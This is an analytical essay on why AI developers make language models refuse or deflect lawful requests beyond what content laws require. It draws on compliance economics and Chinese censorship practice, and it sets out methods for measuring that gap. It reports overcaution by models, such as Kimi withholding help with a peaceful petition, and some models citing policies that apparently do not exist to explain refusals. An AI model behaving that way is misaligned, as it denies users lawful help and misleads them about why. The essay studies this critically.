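# Why AI developers restrict model outputs more than content laws require

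## What counts as going beyond the law

AI developers decide which requests their language models should decline. Some of these limits carry out the law, while others block content that no law forbids. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible case of the second kind, involving Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi supplied a practical framework when asked to help an ordinary citizen organise a petition in a Canadian city. It withheld that help when the same request named Chinese cities and the Chinese government instead, replying that citizens in China may express opinions in accordance with the law and pointing the user to official channels.

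The request described the petition as peaceful and lawful, but "lawful" was the researchers' word, not a Chinese court's finding. Whether Kimi's answer went beyond the law depends on what counts as law in China and on why Kimi gave that answer.

### Over-compliance and its lookalikes

Lawyers who study economic sanctions call this behaviour overcompliance. *Sanctions Overcompliance* (Verdier, 2023) defines it as applying sanctions beyond what the law mandates, as when a US bank ends all business with a Russian bank although the sanctions prohibit only certain account services. Alena Douhan, a United Nations expert on the human-rights effects of sanctions, included motives in her 2022 definition, in which firms restrain themselves to avoid accidental violations, to protect their business or reputation, or to save on compliance costs (quoted in *Balancing Sanctions and Human Rights*, Opinio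 Juris, 2025).

Applied to AI, over-compliance means restricting outputs that the applicable law permits, in order to avoid liability or official displeasure. Anyone can check for such restrictions by sending a model lawful requests and reading the answers, but outsiders mostly have to infer the company's motive.

Verdier's account of how banks go further than sanctions require also fits AI developers fairly well. A bank may deny a sanctioned client services that remain legal. Similarly, a developer whose model must not incite rebellion may make it avoid discussing the government at all. A bank may drop a client that nobody has sanctioned because one of its shareholders is on a sanctions list, much as a developer might block every group that resembles a banned one. A bank may also obey the sanctions of a country whose laws do not bind it. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports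 a similar case from tests by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, queried from an Australian internet address, declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarch.

Several other things look the same from the outside. In plain compliance, the law forbids the content and the developer blocks it. A developer may also have an editorial policy, which is its own view of what its product should write. Lawfare describes how companies can curate data, train models and add safeguards to suit their own preferences and ideologies. In principle, a restriction is editorial policy if the company would keep it even without the legal risk. Technical errors are restrictions nobody intended, such as when a filter blocks a history student's question over one word or the model misreads a harmless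 request.

*That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025) compared models from eight companies and concluded that design choices play a decisive part in how models answer political questions, because training data probably differ little between companies. That is plausible, but it remains an inference because none of the companies disclosed its training data. The conclusion also doesn't explain why each company made the choices it did.

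Asking a model why it refused a request does little to show whether the law required the refusal. In the Oversight Board's tests, some models cited a general policy against criticising named world leaders such as Xi Jinping, then wrote flyers criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III. The Board found no sign that such a policy existed, and it warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable explanation of its behaviour. It wants companies to tell users whether a legal restriction, a company policy, a formal government request or informal pressure shaped an answer.

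### Three legal baselines

A restriction is excessive only relative to a legal baseline, the body of rules it is compared with. The narrowest baseline is the statute alone. A wider one, the published rules, adds technical standards and official guidance. The widest also includes informal demands, which are requirements that officials convey in testing, meetings or warnings but that are not in any published rule.

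China's Interim Measures of 2023 are a regulation rather than an act of the legislature, but they are binding and serve as the statute here. They require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Those terms are broad, but on an ordinary reading they do not cover help with a peaceful petition.

The published rules include the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since November 2025. National standards of this class are nominally voluntary, but this one supports the registration of public chatbots. It widens the restricted area in some places, since its list of 31 safety risks includes harming the national image. It also limits refusals. Models must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal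 or "unhealthy" content, but "all other questions shall be answered". Assessors test this by drawing at least 300 questions from a bank that the model should not refuse, on topics such as China's political system and history. A model that refuses more than 5 percent of them fails the assessment, so enough needless refusals can put a model in breach of the published rules.

Informal demands are the hardest to document. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (Bit Wise), which drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024, reported that companies gave the internet regulator test accounts before launch and could have to retrain a model several times before officials were satisfied with its behaviour. No official document disclosed what the officials tested. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) reported that the questions covered sensitive political topics and President Xi. Both accounts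 predate the 2025 standard, and the lawyers said the procedure could change within three months, so the accounts are better evidence that informal demands exist than of what those demands are today.

Suppose an official had told Moonshot AI, during testing, that Kimi must not help anyone organise petitions in China. (Nothing in the experiment shows that this happened; Liu and colleagues observed the answers, not the decisions behind them.) Kimi's answer about the petition would still go beyond what the Interim Measures alone require. It would also go beyond the published rules, unless an assessor would treat the petition as a threat to social stability. But if the baseline includes the official's demand, the same answer counts as compliance.

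Both readings are valid. A company that cannot launch without the regulator's approval has little reason to care whether a demand is written down. It matters a good deal to users, because nobody can look up or challenge a rule that was only stated in a meeting. Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour only with rules they can read, so some of the restrictions they count as going beyond the law may be compliance with instructions they have never seen. The difficulty extends beyond China. FIRE, an American free-speech group, worries about "jawboning", informal government pressure on private companies, and proposes a law that would require federal officials to disclose their communications with chatbot providers about content moderation.

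### Where developers build restrictions in

A developer can restrict a model's outputs before training it, by choosing the training data. The Chinese standard requires providers to filter all training data and rules out any source in which more than 5 percent of the sampled content is illegal or unhealthy. A model trained on little material about an event can provide little information about it, and this restriction may never show up as a refusal.

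Most of a model's refusals come from training that follows the first phase, in which the model learns to predict text. In this later stage, developers train the model on examples of good and bad answers or reward the answers they prefer. According to the lawyers in Bit Wise's account, companies repeated this stage for the regulator. Developers can also write instructions, usually called a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's question and which they can change without retraining it.

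A filter sits outside the model and blocks or removes a user's input or the model's output. Filters often match keywords, and the Chinese standard's reference method describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. Liu and colleagues allowed for such filters in their tests by counting it as a refusal when the service for Qwen, Alibaba's model, returned a failed "data inspection" instead of an answer.

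Who encounters a restriction depends on where the company applies it. Filters and instructions affect the service on which the company installs them. Restrictions learned in training are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so they are present in every copy, including copies of "open-weight" models that anyone may download. Someone who sees only the answer usually cannot tell whether it resulted from a filter, an instruction or training.

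### Refusal, deflection and the chilling effect

A refusal is a response that declines the request outright, whether it comes from the model or the service. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) treats censorship as a special form of refusal that keeps outputs in line with laws, policies and regulations. That definition is too narrow, because a model can withhold help without declining the request.

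Deflection means withholding the requested help without openly refusing, for instance by changing the subject or pointing to official channels. When testers for Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* asked Chinese chatbots about the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo, the chatbots gave no information about him and suggested changing the subject. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) documents milder versions in OpenAI's models, which gave users a neutral summary or redacted copy instead of the text they had requested, or stopped partway through it. Deflection can be hard to distinguish from refusal. Liu and colleagues describe Kimi's petition reply as a refusal, although it also sent the user to official channels.

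Counting only refusals would make the Chinese-developed models in that experiment look more helpful in Chinese than they are, because deflections made up 23 percent of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English.

Studies also use the terms "hard" and "soft" differently. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) gives evasive language as an example of soft censorship, while Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues use "soft moderation" to mean an answer that argues against what the user asked for. The two studies' figures under these labels therefore do not measure the same thing.

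A chilling effect is the loss of lawful expression that fear of legal consequences causes. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a US Supreme Court case about threatening messages, describes it as a ban on unprotected activity unduly deterring protected activity. Justice Elena Kagan explained in the Court's opinion that speakers may hold back because they are unsure whether their speech is lawful, worry that the legal system will make a mistake, or fear the expense of a legal case. Some scholars use the term more broadly. Jon Penney, whose work is presented in Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026), applies it to self-censorship under any perceived threat, including surveillance.

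The chilling effect is what people lose when a developer over-complies. In the classic cases, speakers stay silent because they fear being punished themselves. With a chatbot, the user goes without an answer because the developer fears punishment.

### The laws in question

Rules on political content are the broadest, ranging from China's ban on inciting people to subvert state power to Thailand's protection of its king. Defamation law covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) gives a chatbot's demonstrably false statements as an example of output that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, may not protect. Election law now includes a patchwork of US state measures on political deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated recordings or images. Rules protecting minors can govern access as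 well as content. The Chinese standard, for example, requires providers to keep minors off services unsuitable for them.

Liability for harmful advice concerns who pays when a model's output leads to injury. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2024) ask in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* whether US law makes developers liable for dangerous outputs, such as a recipe for an atomic bomb. According to Stanford HAI's *Who's Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?*, claimants will generally face First Amendment obstacles, and some defendants could still be immune under Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what other people post.

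### Why a model is not a social platform

The main difference, reflected in Section 230, is that a social platform carries text its users wrote, while a model composes the text. The platform decides whether a post may circulate, but a model's developer decides what the system will write or help anyone write. Liu and colleagues observe that this brings restrictions into ordinary tasks such as drafting, translating and organising, which platform moderation never touched.

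The developer also has to decide in advance what to restrict. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?* points out that an AI developer, unlike a newspaper publisher, cannot review every sentence before it goes out. The developer can restrict whole categories of request and hope that the categories are about right.

Refusals are hard to observe from outside. People can notice when a platform deletes a post, and researchers can count the deletions, but a refusal appears only on one person's screen. That person rarely knows whether the model would have answered someone who asked about another country or in another language. Much of what outsiders know about refusals therefore comes from researchers' test requests rather than real users' questions.

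## Why vague rules and uncertain enforcement produce excess restriction

A developer that sets limits in advance must guess how a court or regulator would interpret answers its model has not yet written, and whether anyone would act on that interpretation. These guesses can lead the developer to refuse a whole topic when the law bans only a little of the content within it, but they sometimes lead to no restriction at all.

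### The decision on one topic

Let b be what the developer gains from one more answer, such as a little revenue or a user who comes back. Let p be the chance that a court or regulator would judge the answer a violation, e the chance that somebody then enforces the rule, and D the sanction, measured in the same units as b. A developer that cares only about its average gain answers when

b > p × e × D.

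Multiplying p by e is a simplification because it treats doubt about the law and doubt about enforcement as interchangeable, although people often respond to them differently.

Suppose that b is 1, D is 200 and p is 1 percent. Out of every 100 answers on the topic, one would break the law, and the developer cannot tell which. If enforcement is certain, the expected loss on each answer is 0.01 × 200 = 2, but an answer brings in only 1. Even a developer that reads the law correctly and is not unusually timid therefore refuses the whole topic, giving up 99 lawful answers for each violation it avoids.

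If regulators act on only one violation in five, the expected loss falls to 0.4 and the model answers every request, including the one in a hundred that it should have declined. The developer switches from refusing to answering when e drops below 50 percent. If e stays at 20 percent, a legislature can bring the refusals back by raising the sanction above 500.

The number of lawful requests a developer refuses also depends on how well it can sort requests. If a filter could narrow 100 requests to 10 that were certain to include the one unlawful request, the developer would refuse those 10 and answer the other 90. It would then refuse 9 lawful requests instead of 99. But a filter costs money to build and maintain, and for a topic that few users ask about, refusing everything may be cheaper.

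### How far past the standard

Most developers choose among many degrees of restriction, not just between answering everything and refusing everything. Richard Craswell and John Calfee studied this kind of choice for companies in general, first in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and then in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Applied to a developer facing a fixed sanction, their model says to choose the level of restriction r that minimises

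C(r) + P(r)D.

C(r) is the developer's loss from restriction r, mainly because the model becomes less useful. P(r) is the chance that the developer still incurs the sanction D, and it falls as r rises. The developer keeps tightening restrictions as long as the next step reduces expected sanctions by more than it increases C(r).

A hypothetical example shows how uncertainty affects this choice. The level of restriction, r, runs from 0, where the model answers everything in some field, to 100, where it refuses everything. The cost of restriction is r²/100, so each step costs more than the one before. D is 80, and enforcement is certain. The developer's best guess is always that the law requires 50. Only the width of the range around that guess changes, and every value in the range is equally likely.

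| Where the developer thinks the legal standard lies | Restriction it chooses |
|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | 50 |
| Somewhere from 40 to 60 | 60 |
| Somewhere from 20 to 80 | about 67 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 100 | 40 |

If the developer knows only that the legal standard lies between 40 and 60, each extra point of restriction in that range cuts the chance of a sanction by 5 percentage points. That saves 4 in expected penalties and costs at most 1.2, so the developer restricts up to 60. If the standard could lie anywhere on the scale, an extra point cuts the chance by only 1 percentage point and saves 0.8. The developer then stops at 40, below its best guess of the standard, because it would have to give up a great deal to become noticeably safer.

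When enforcement is weak, a developer may do less than the law requires, even if the law is clear. If regulators pursue one violation in four, ignoring a known standard of 50 costs the developer 20 on average, less than the 25 it costs to comply.

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, derived the two opposing pressures for a case in which the sanction grows with the harm. In their example a railway chooses how much risk to take that sparks from its trains will set fire to neighbouring fields. If a court finds that the railway took more risk than the law allows, the railway pays for all the expected damage. Write x for the amount of risk, L(x) for the expected damage and F(x) for the chance that the court finds the railway liable. At x*, the amount of risk that is best for society as a whole, the railway's gain from taking slightly more risk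 is

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*).

L′ and F′ are the rates at which damage and the chance of liability rise with risk. The part before the minus sign reflects the possibility that the railway escapes liability and someone else bears the extra damage, which tempts it to be careless. The part after the minus sign reflects the higher chance of having to pay for all the damage, which pushes it towards caution. If the caution term is larger, the railway takes less risk than would be best for everyone. (Calfee and Craswell therefore measure overcompliance against what is best for society, not against the text of the law. The two coincide if lawmakers have set the standard at the best level.)

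The push towards excess caution comes entirely from a sudden jump in the penalty at the legal limit. Calfee and Craswell also considered a rule under which a violator pays only for the damage beyond what a lawful level of risk would have caused. Under that rule, a company that barely crosses the line owes almost nothing, so the push towards excess caution disappears and uncertainty can only make companies too lax. A fixed fine or the loss of a licence restores the jump, because a company that has just crossed the line faces the same penalty as one that has gone far beyond it.

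Calfee and Craswell showed that honest mistakes by courts need not cancel out, even if they are as likely to be too lenient as too strict. When errors are spread evenly around the best level of care, companies tend to overcomply if the damage at that level is large and to undercomply if it is close to zero. Risk aversion makes companies more cautious when violators pay for the full damage. These findings also conflict with the standard advice to raise penalties in proportion to the odds of escaping them. If a penalty jumps sharply once a company crosses the legal line, and already causes too much caution, lowering it may be the right correction.

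Later work does not settle whether legal uncertainty usually raises or lowers compliance. *Probabilistic Compliance* finds that companies tend to take more compliant legal positions when uncertainty is lower, and that they are also better off. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that a company may raise or lower its effort only slightly in response to greater uncertainty, and that its main loss comes from the greater chance that a regulator disapproves of what it does. They use this to explain why large, well-advised companies lobby for clear rules and even accept stricter ones to get them. A company's complaints about a vague law are therefore weak evidence that the law has made it restrict more.

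### Penalties without the rewards of speaking

There are reasons to expect b to be small. Legal scholars have studied the problem as collateral censorship, a term Michael Meyerson coined in 1995. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) describes it as the state targeting one party to control the speech of another. If the targeted party is an internet company and the speaker is one of its countless users, the company will err on the side of caution, because turning away a few speakers hardly hurts its business, whereas repeated liability for what users say might cripple it.

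Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, explains why a website has less incentive to keep a comment online than the person who wrote it. People post reviews and comments to build a reputation, take revenge on a bad company, repay a community that helped them or express themselves. The website gets none of these benefits, and any advertising revenue it earns hardly changes when one comment is removed. The website is also less able to defend the comment, because the author usually knows the underlying facts and had time to check them, while the website must assess an enormous number of comments quickly.

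Wu gives the example of a finance message board. An operator that is liable for defamatory posts has reason to remove every allegation of corporate wrongdoing, true or false. Genuine whistleblowing posts may be among the most valuable on the board, but they are also among the riskiest to carry. Making the operator liable only after someone complains does not solve the problem, because the operator may then remove any post that draws a complaint.

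Suppose that, in the earlier calculation, each answer is worth 5 to the user on top of the 1 the developer earns, and that the sanction of 200 fairly measures the harm from a violation. Answering then produces benefits of 6 against an expected loss of 2. The developer still refuses, because it would bear the whole expected loss but receive only 1 of the benefits.

It is less clear whether AI developers count as intermediaries in this sense. Balkin sees no special problem with holding a company liable for speech by someone within the same firm, or a publisher liable for an author's book, because the law assumes that they have a stake in defending the speech. Wu adds that a company with an original speaker's incentives should face a speaker's liability. A chatbot's developer seems more like a publisher than a message board because it builds the system that composes the text.

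An AI company's incentives, though, look more like the message board's than a newspaper's. A newspaper has a reporter who believes in the story and an editor who chose to run it. No one at an AI company has that attachment to a particular answer, and a subscriber who pays for help with coding will probably not cancel over one refused question about politics. The term fits best when a user wants help with their own speech, such as drafting a petition, because the company's caution then suppresses what someone else is trying to say. When a user only wants information, the economic logic applies better than the definition does.

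Liu and colleagues apply that logic to Chinese developers and argue that the company's interests differ from the state's. An authoritarian government has reasons to tolerate some criticism, because it can learn from complaints which officials and policies are failing. A developer gains nothing from that information and takes a risk by letting the criticism through. On this account, refusing broadly may serve the company better than copying the government's more selective censorship, so the company could restrict more than the officials it fears would want.

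### Vagueness as a method of rule

Perry Link, an American scholar of Chinese language and politics, argued in *The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, a 2002 essay on ChinaFile, that the Chinese Communist Party uses vagueness on purpose. Link compared the Party's power to censor with a giant snake coiled in a chandelier above a room. The snake rarely moves and never explains what it forbids, so the people below decide for themselves what might provoke it and adjust their behavior. China banned Link himself from the mainland in 1996, according to The Wire China's *Perry Link on Living with the Anaconda in the Chandelier* (2025).

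Link contrasted this with the Soviet Union, where officials published handbooks of forbidden phrases and a large bureaucracy enforced them. A precise list tells writers what to avoid and what they can safely say. A vague accusation makes more people pull back, and in more areas of life, since any of them might be doing whatever the accused person did. Link added that police can use vagueness to extract confessions, by telling prisoners that they already know their crime, and that leaders can use it to arrest whomever they like while still citing a rule.

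The essay's main example is the 2001 arrest of two sociologists, Gao Zhan and Li Shaomin, on spying charges. The authorities accused them of collecting "internal" documents, which many other scholars did without trouble. That summer a young professor at an American university cancelled a research trip to China because she had no idea what would cause trouble. She did not think it would be her topic, the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907.

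Link's evidence is a set of cases like this one, many from his own circle. He believed a record number of overseas Chinese scholars had cancelled trips that summer but said no statistics existed. The essay's account of how the mechanism works is persuasive, but its evidence cannot show how large the effects are.

The size of the penalty explains why Link's account is consistent with the Craswell–Calfee model, even though very wide uncertainty in that model leaves a company short of the standard. In the invented example, the developer that thought the standard could lie anywhere from 0 to 100 chose a restriction of 40 when the sanction was 80, but would refuse everything if the sanction were 200. Link's writers and scholars risked losing their jobs, visas and sometimes their freedom, so a small chance of punishment was enough to deter them.

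People who cannot look up the rules have to estimate that chance, and in China they often do so by telling stories about someone who went too far and what happened next. Stern and Hassid's *Amplifying Silence* (2012), as quoted in the course notes *Week 13*, calls these stories "control parables". They teach the listener why some action is dangerous or even impossible, but they may also encourage a risk. They are speculative and often come from ordinary people rather than officials, though ambiguous new regulations produce them too. The listener is guessing p and e from a handful of dramatic cases, which is a poor sample because the cases in which someone crossed the same line and nothing happened make less interesting stories.

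*Controlling the Chinese Media* (2008) argues that this kind of "regime of uncertainty" helps explain why the state kept control of the press even as the media became more commercial. But the state also gives the media specific instructions. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, analysed 1,403 secret directives from the propaganda authorities and found that over the years they banned fewer reports and issued more guidance on how to cover the news.

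Companies seem to receive both vague and specific orders. A former employee of Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service, described a specialist at the company who attended government meetings and returned with "very vague orders", and said that even the Ministry of Agriculture could order posts removed. China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News* describes internal company logs that show a team of roughly 150 censors carrying out government directives. A specific directive settles one case, but vague orders leave the company to work out what officials might want in all the others.

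The broad wording of China's AI rules doesn't prove that officials wanted to frighten developers, since lawmakers also write broadly when they can't foresee what a new technology will do. Whatever the drafters' motive, a developer's decision about how much to restrict depends on how unclear the rule is and how severe the penalty is.

### What changes with a language model

CPJ's *Challenged in China* (2013) explains that on Chinese microblogs such as Weibo, some keywords blocked a post outright, while others sent it to a human editor or only kept it out of search results. A chatbot's answers go out without human review, and FIRE warns that developers facing liability could therefore block whole subjects. FIRE campaigns against such liability and supports its warning with an argument rather than data. But the argument follows from the earlier calculation, in which the developer blocks lawful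 answers because it can't sort requests precisely enough.

Developers also set policy for an enormous number of conversations at once. A model trained on a misreading of a defamation rule repeats the mistake to everyone who asks, whereas a lawyer who misreads the rule gives one client bad advice. Whether this correlation between mistakes makes the developer more cautious depends on what triggers the penalty.

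A developer whose model gives 1,000 answers, each with a 1 percent chance of breaking the law, can expect an average of 10 violations. If the mistakes are independent, at least one violation is almost certain. If all the answers depend on the same doubtful point of law, there is a 99 percent chance of no violations and a 1 percent chance of 1,000. A developer that pays a fixed fine per violation and doesn't mind risk will treat the two cases alike, because the average is the same. Independent mistakes are more dangerous when a regulator shuts services down over a single bad answer. The shared mistake is more dangerous when a regulator overlooks isolated violations but punishes patterns, or when thousands of users sue together. Developers that fear being punished for a pattern therefore have good reason to stay well away from any unsettled legal question that many users ask about.

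The largest possible sanction is often losing permission to operate, which is a real risk where a service needs official approval, as public chatbots do in China. The developer then stands to lose the service's entire future profit. If that profit is $100 million and one answer earns a cent, the answer is worth giving only if the chance of losing the licence over it is below one in ten billion. No developer can estimate odds that small, so it can only judge whether a topic looks dangerous.

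Chinese internet companies have seen the government shut down services. In April 2018 it closed Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke-sharing site, even though the site rarely carried criticism of the government or calls for collective action. Its users had begun to meet offline and to greet each other with coded honks of their car horns. Caution can also help a company beat its competitors. Bill Bishop, who edits a newsletter about China, told CPJ that Weibo's owner, Sina, came to lead its market partly because it knew how to stay on good terms with the government, unlike its rival Fanfou.

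Baker and Raskolnikov find that companies indifferent to risk can benefit from greater legal uncertainty if they act only after a cautious regulator has given approval. This may apply to a chatbot before its launch, but it doesn't apply afterwards, when the chatbot answers millions of requests that no official has seen.

### Where the account fails

The calculation predicts blanket refusal only while b stays small, and competition can make b large. A user who gets a refusal from one chatbot can ask another within a minute, and may not come back. Wu responds to the claim that lost customers and bad publicity will restrain excessive blocking on websites by arguing that users often lack a real choice, don't know what a company has removed and find it troublesome to switch. Switching is easier for many chatbot users than it was for message board members, and users can see a refusal, though deflection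 is harder to notice. Switching may not help where every available service faces the same regulator, as inside China.

Chinese social media offer the best evidence that companies facing an intimidating state may still restrict less than it wants. Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, notes that the platforms are full of criticism of the government and even posts that try to organise opposition. Miller attributes this largely to the companies, whose interests differ from those of the government that assigns them the censoring, whereas other scholars had attributed it to deliberate tolerance or a lack of capacity. Lagerkvist (2012), in *Principal-Agent Dilemma in China's Social Media Sector*, likewise argues that such companies comply only conditionally. The logs from Weibo show signs of the same conflict between satisfying the authorities and keeping users active.

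Liu and colleagues expect developers to restrict more than the state would, while Miller describes platforms that restrict less. Both assume that a company's interests differ from the government's. The results may differ because political content is worth less to a chatbot company than to a social network. Arguments about the news keep people on a social network, whereas a chatbot can earn most of its money from homework, office work and code. If so, a chatbot company loses far less revenue by refusing political questions than Weibo does by deleting political posts. This is a guess, and neither work tests it.

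Low odds of detection weaken the account further. Officials and angry readers can find a public post on a social network, but a regulator learns of a chatbot's answer only by testing the model or seeing a shared screenshot. For most conversations, e must be tiny. It is much higher for questions that officials are likely to try themselves, so a developer that follows the calculation should heavily restrict answers to those questions and neglect equally unlawful answers to obscure ones. Uniform caution across a whole field would need another explanation, such as the developer being unable to tell which questions officials will ask.

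Some firms ignore the law altogether. A start-up with few assets can't lose more than it owns, however large the fine, and a developer with no staff or business in a country may never face that country's sanctions. Others knowingly accept the danger. *Pressing Back* (Hassid, 2010), which drew on interviews over 14 months with Chinese news workers and others, found that journalists in one of the world's most tightly controlled media systems sometimes take extraordinary risks to expose wrongdoing by the powerful. A reporter may care enough about a story to risk punishment, an attachment that an AI company lacks towards a single answer.

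The account is also too easy to fit to the facts afterward. Outsiders rarely know b, p, e or D for any developer, so they can attribute a model's refusal to a severe sanction and its answer to weak enforcement. The formula also works if D is the harm from bad publicity and no law is involved. A better test would be a change in the law that left the rest of a company's situation the same, and researchers have looked for such changes affecting online platforms.

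## How to measure the gap between the law and a model's behaviour

To tell whether a change in the law made a developer more cautious, researchers need to measure how cautious its model was relative to the law before the change. They have to count both answers the model restricts although the law permits them and answers it supplies although the law forbids them. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only requests for forbidden answers, because it would never make the second kind of error.

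A researcher first chooses which law to apply, writes requests for content on both sides of the legal line, and asks lawyers to label the requested content as legal or illegal. They then collect the model's answers, code them and compute two rates. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the requests and labelling them.

### Fixing the law and writing the prompts

Whether a request is lawful depends on the country and the date, so the researcher has to choose both, along with a legal baseline. A study can use two baselines. Lawyers label each prompt under the statute alone and then under the statute with its published guidance, and the researcher scores the same answers against both sets of labels.

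To measure over-compliance, the lawyers need to judge whether the service may lawfully produce the requested text, rather than whether the user is breaking the law. A user who asks how to hide smuggled goods is planning a crime, but the developer doesn't necessarily break the law if its model answers.

Pairs of prompts that differ in one legally important fact are especially informative. For example, two users might ask for a post saying that a mayor took bribes, with one mentioning that a court convicted the mayor of it and the other mentioning that the story is invented. A model that tracks defamation law will write the first post and refuse the second, while one that refuses both is probably reacting to the topic. Liu and colleagues used the same technique to compare places, including fictional cities.

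The choice of lawful prompts can decide the result. Almost any model would score near zero on requests for cake recipes, and the same model could look very restrictive on requests that are only just lawful. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, warn that a test built from prompts that earlier models refused is tied to those models. They took passages from published criminal rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and selected them by how severe the content was, whether or not any model had refused them. This avoids the bias, but 89 percent of the 100 passages they kept contain sexual content or concern minors, so their results describe unusually disturbing material. A random sample of real users' requests would be better, but only developers have one. Outside researchers can at least report results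 for each topic separately.

Telling a model that a request is lawful can make it refuse more or less often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more often when the user invoked legal authority, and cites a similar result for explicit authorisation in cybersecurity. But Wuhrmann and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.3 refused about half as often when a one-sentence system prompt identified the court. Researchers should therefore keep such statements the same across the whole test set or vary them deliberately.

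### Asking lawyers for labels

Lawyers should label each requested output lawful or unlawful before they see how any model responded. They also need a third label, "disputed", for prompts they can't agree on, and there may be many of those.

In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked three annotators to judge whether each of 100 hateful English tweets could be prosecuted under Greek, Italian and UK law. The annotators were a doctoral candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a person with a master's degree in European law. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Average kappa was 0.19 for Greek law, 0.42 for Italian law and 0.43 for UK law. All three annotators gave the same answer on only 52 tweets under Greek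 law, 67 under Italian law and 67 under UK law.

Much of the disagreement concerned whether a tweet incited violence, which is hard to judge without context. Two annotators thought that "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall" did not necessarily show a racial motive. The third considered the political climate and the reference to the wall on the US–Mexico border, and judged the tweet prosecutable. Tweets that crowdworkers had already labelled hateful probably produce more disagreement than a broader set of prompts would. The work was slow but feasible. Each annotator spent about three hours studying the laws and seven judging the tweets, so judging 1,000 prompts at that pace would take one person about 70 hours.

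Breaking the legal question into steps shows where annotators disagree. In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020), annotators applied EU law on incitement in stages. They agreed fairly well on which group a post targeted and what the post did to it (kappa 0.52 to 0.70), but less on whether the post was punishable (0.33 to 0.43). Missing facts cause some of the remaining disagreement. *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023) let ten law students, working with Canadian law, mark a statement as unclear when its meaning depended on context they didn't have. This is less of a problem for test prompts than for tweets, because the person writing a prompt can include the missing facts.

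Lawyers in a study will disagree about some prompts, however carefully the researcher writes them. Labelling these prompts by majority vote would hide the legal uncertainty that might make a developer cautious, since the developer's lawyers may well disagree about them too.

Language models make poor substitutes for lawyers, though they would be much cheaper. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, von Cossel (2026) had six models judge German social media posts under section 130(1) of the Criminal Code, which prohibits incitement to hatred. With only a short instruction, the models caught 89 to 100 percent of the posts that human annotators considered criminal, but 63 to 72 percent of the posts they flagged were lawful according to the same annotators. Most of the models also flagged posts about Holocaust denial, which a different subsection covers.

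If a researcher used such a model to label prompts, it would mislabel many offensive but lawful requests as unlawful. Those are the lawful requests a chatbot is most likely to refuse, so its measured over-compliance rate would be too low.

Von Cossel greatly reduced the false alarms by giving the models narrow questions and combining their answers with fixed legal logic. Even then, at least 38 percent of the posts each model flagged were lawful in a test on 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, although that sample contained only nine criminal posts. Newer models have trouble with other offences too. In *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) tested four models on German insult and defamation law. In their best configurations, the models flagged too many posts and still missed between 26 and 57 percent of the criminal ones.

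### Collecting and coding the answers

A model's behaviour can depend on the language used. When Wuhrmann and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 to translate passages from Swiss rulings, it refused 13.6 percent of the requests for French output and 1.9 percent of those for German, although Swiss criminal law is the same in both languages. A test for a given country should therefore use the languages in which people there write to chatbots, and a lawyer should check that each translation keeps its legal meaning.

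Researchers can query a model through the company's app or through its programming interface (API), which lets other software connect to the model and is easier to automate. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent their 512 lawful but controversial prompts through APIs. The same companies' apps may have their own instructions and filters, so they might have given different answers. The overview *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* notes that adding a safety-oriented system prompt made models reject more requests, both harmful and harmless. Where the law regulates services to the public, as China's AI rules do, the app is the right thing to test. Comparing its answers with those from the API, or from a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, helps to show how much of the restriction comes from the app.

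A model can respond differently to the same prompt each time it is sent. Wuhrmann and colleagues sent each prompt three times and attributed 27 percent of the variation in their results to chance. A prompt that the model restricts in one run out of three should count as one-third restricted. Repeating a prompt improves the estimate for that prompt but doesn't increase the sample size, so 100 prompts sent three times each are still a sample of 100.

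Coders then sort the answers into refusals, deflections and help. The over-compliance rate counts refusals and deflections as restrictions. This step is far more reliable than legal labelling. Liu and colleagues had two AI reviewers code the answers, and the reviewers agreed on which were refusals with a kappa of 0.93. In a check on 480 answers, agreement was 0.89 between two human coders and 0.94 between the human and AI codes.

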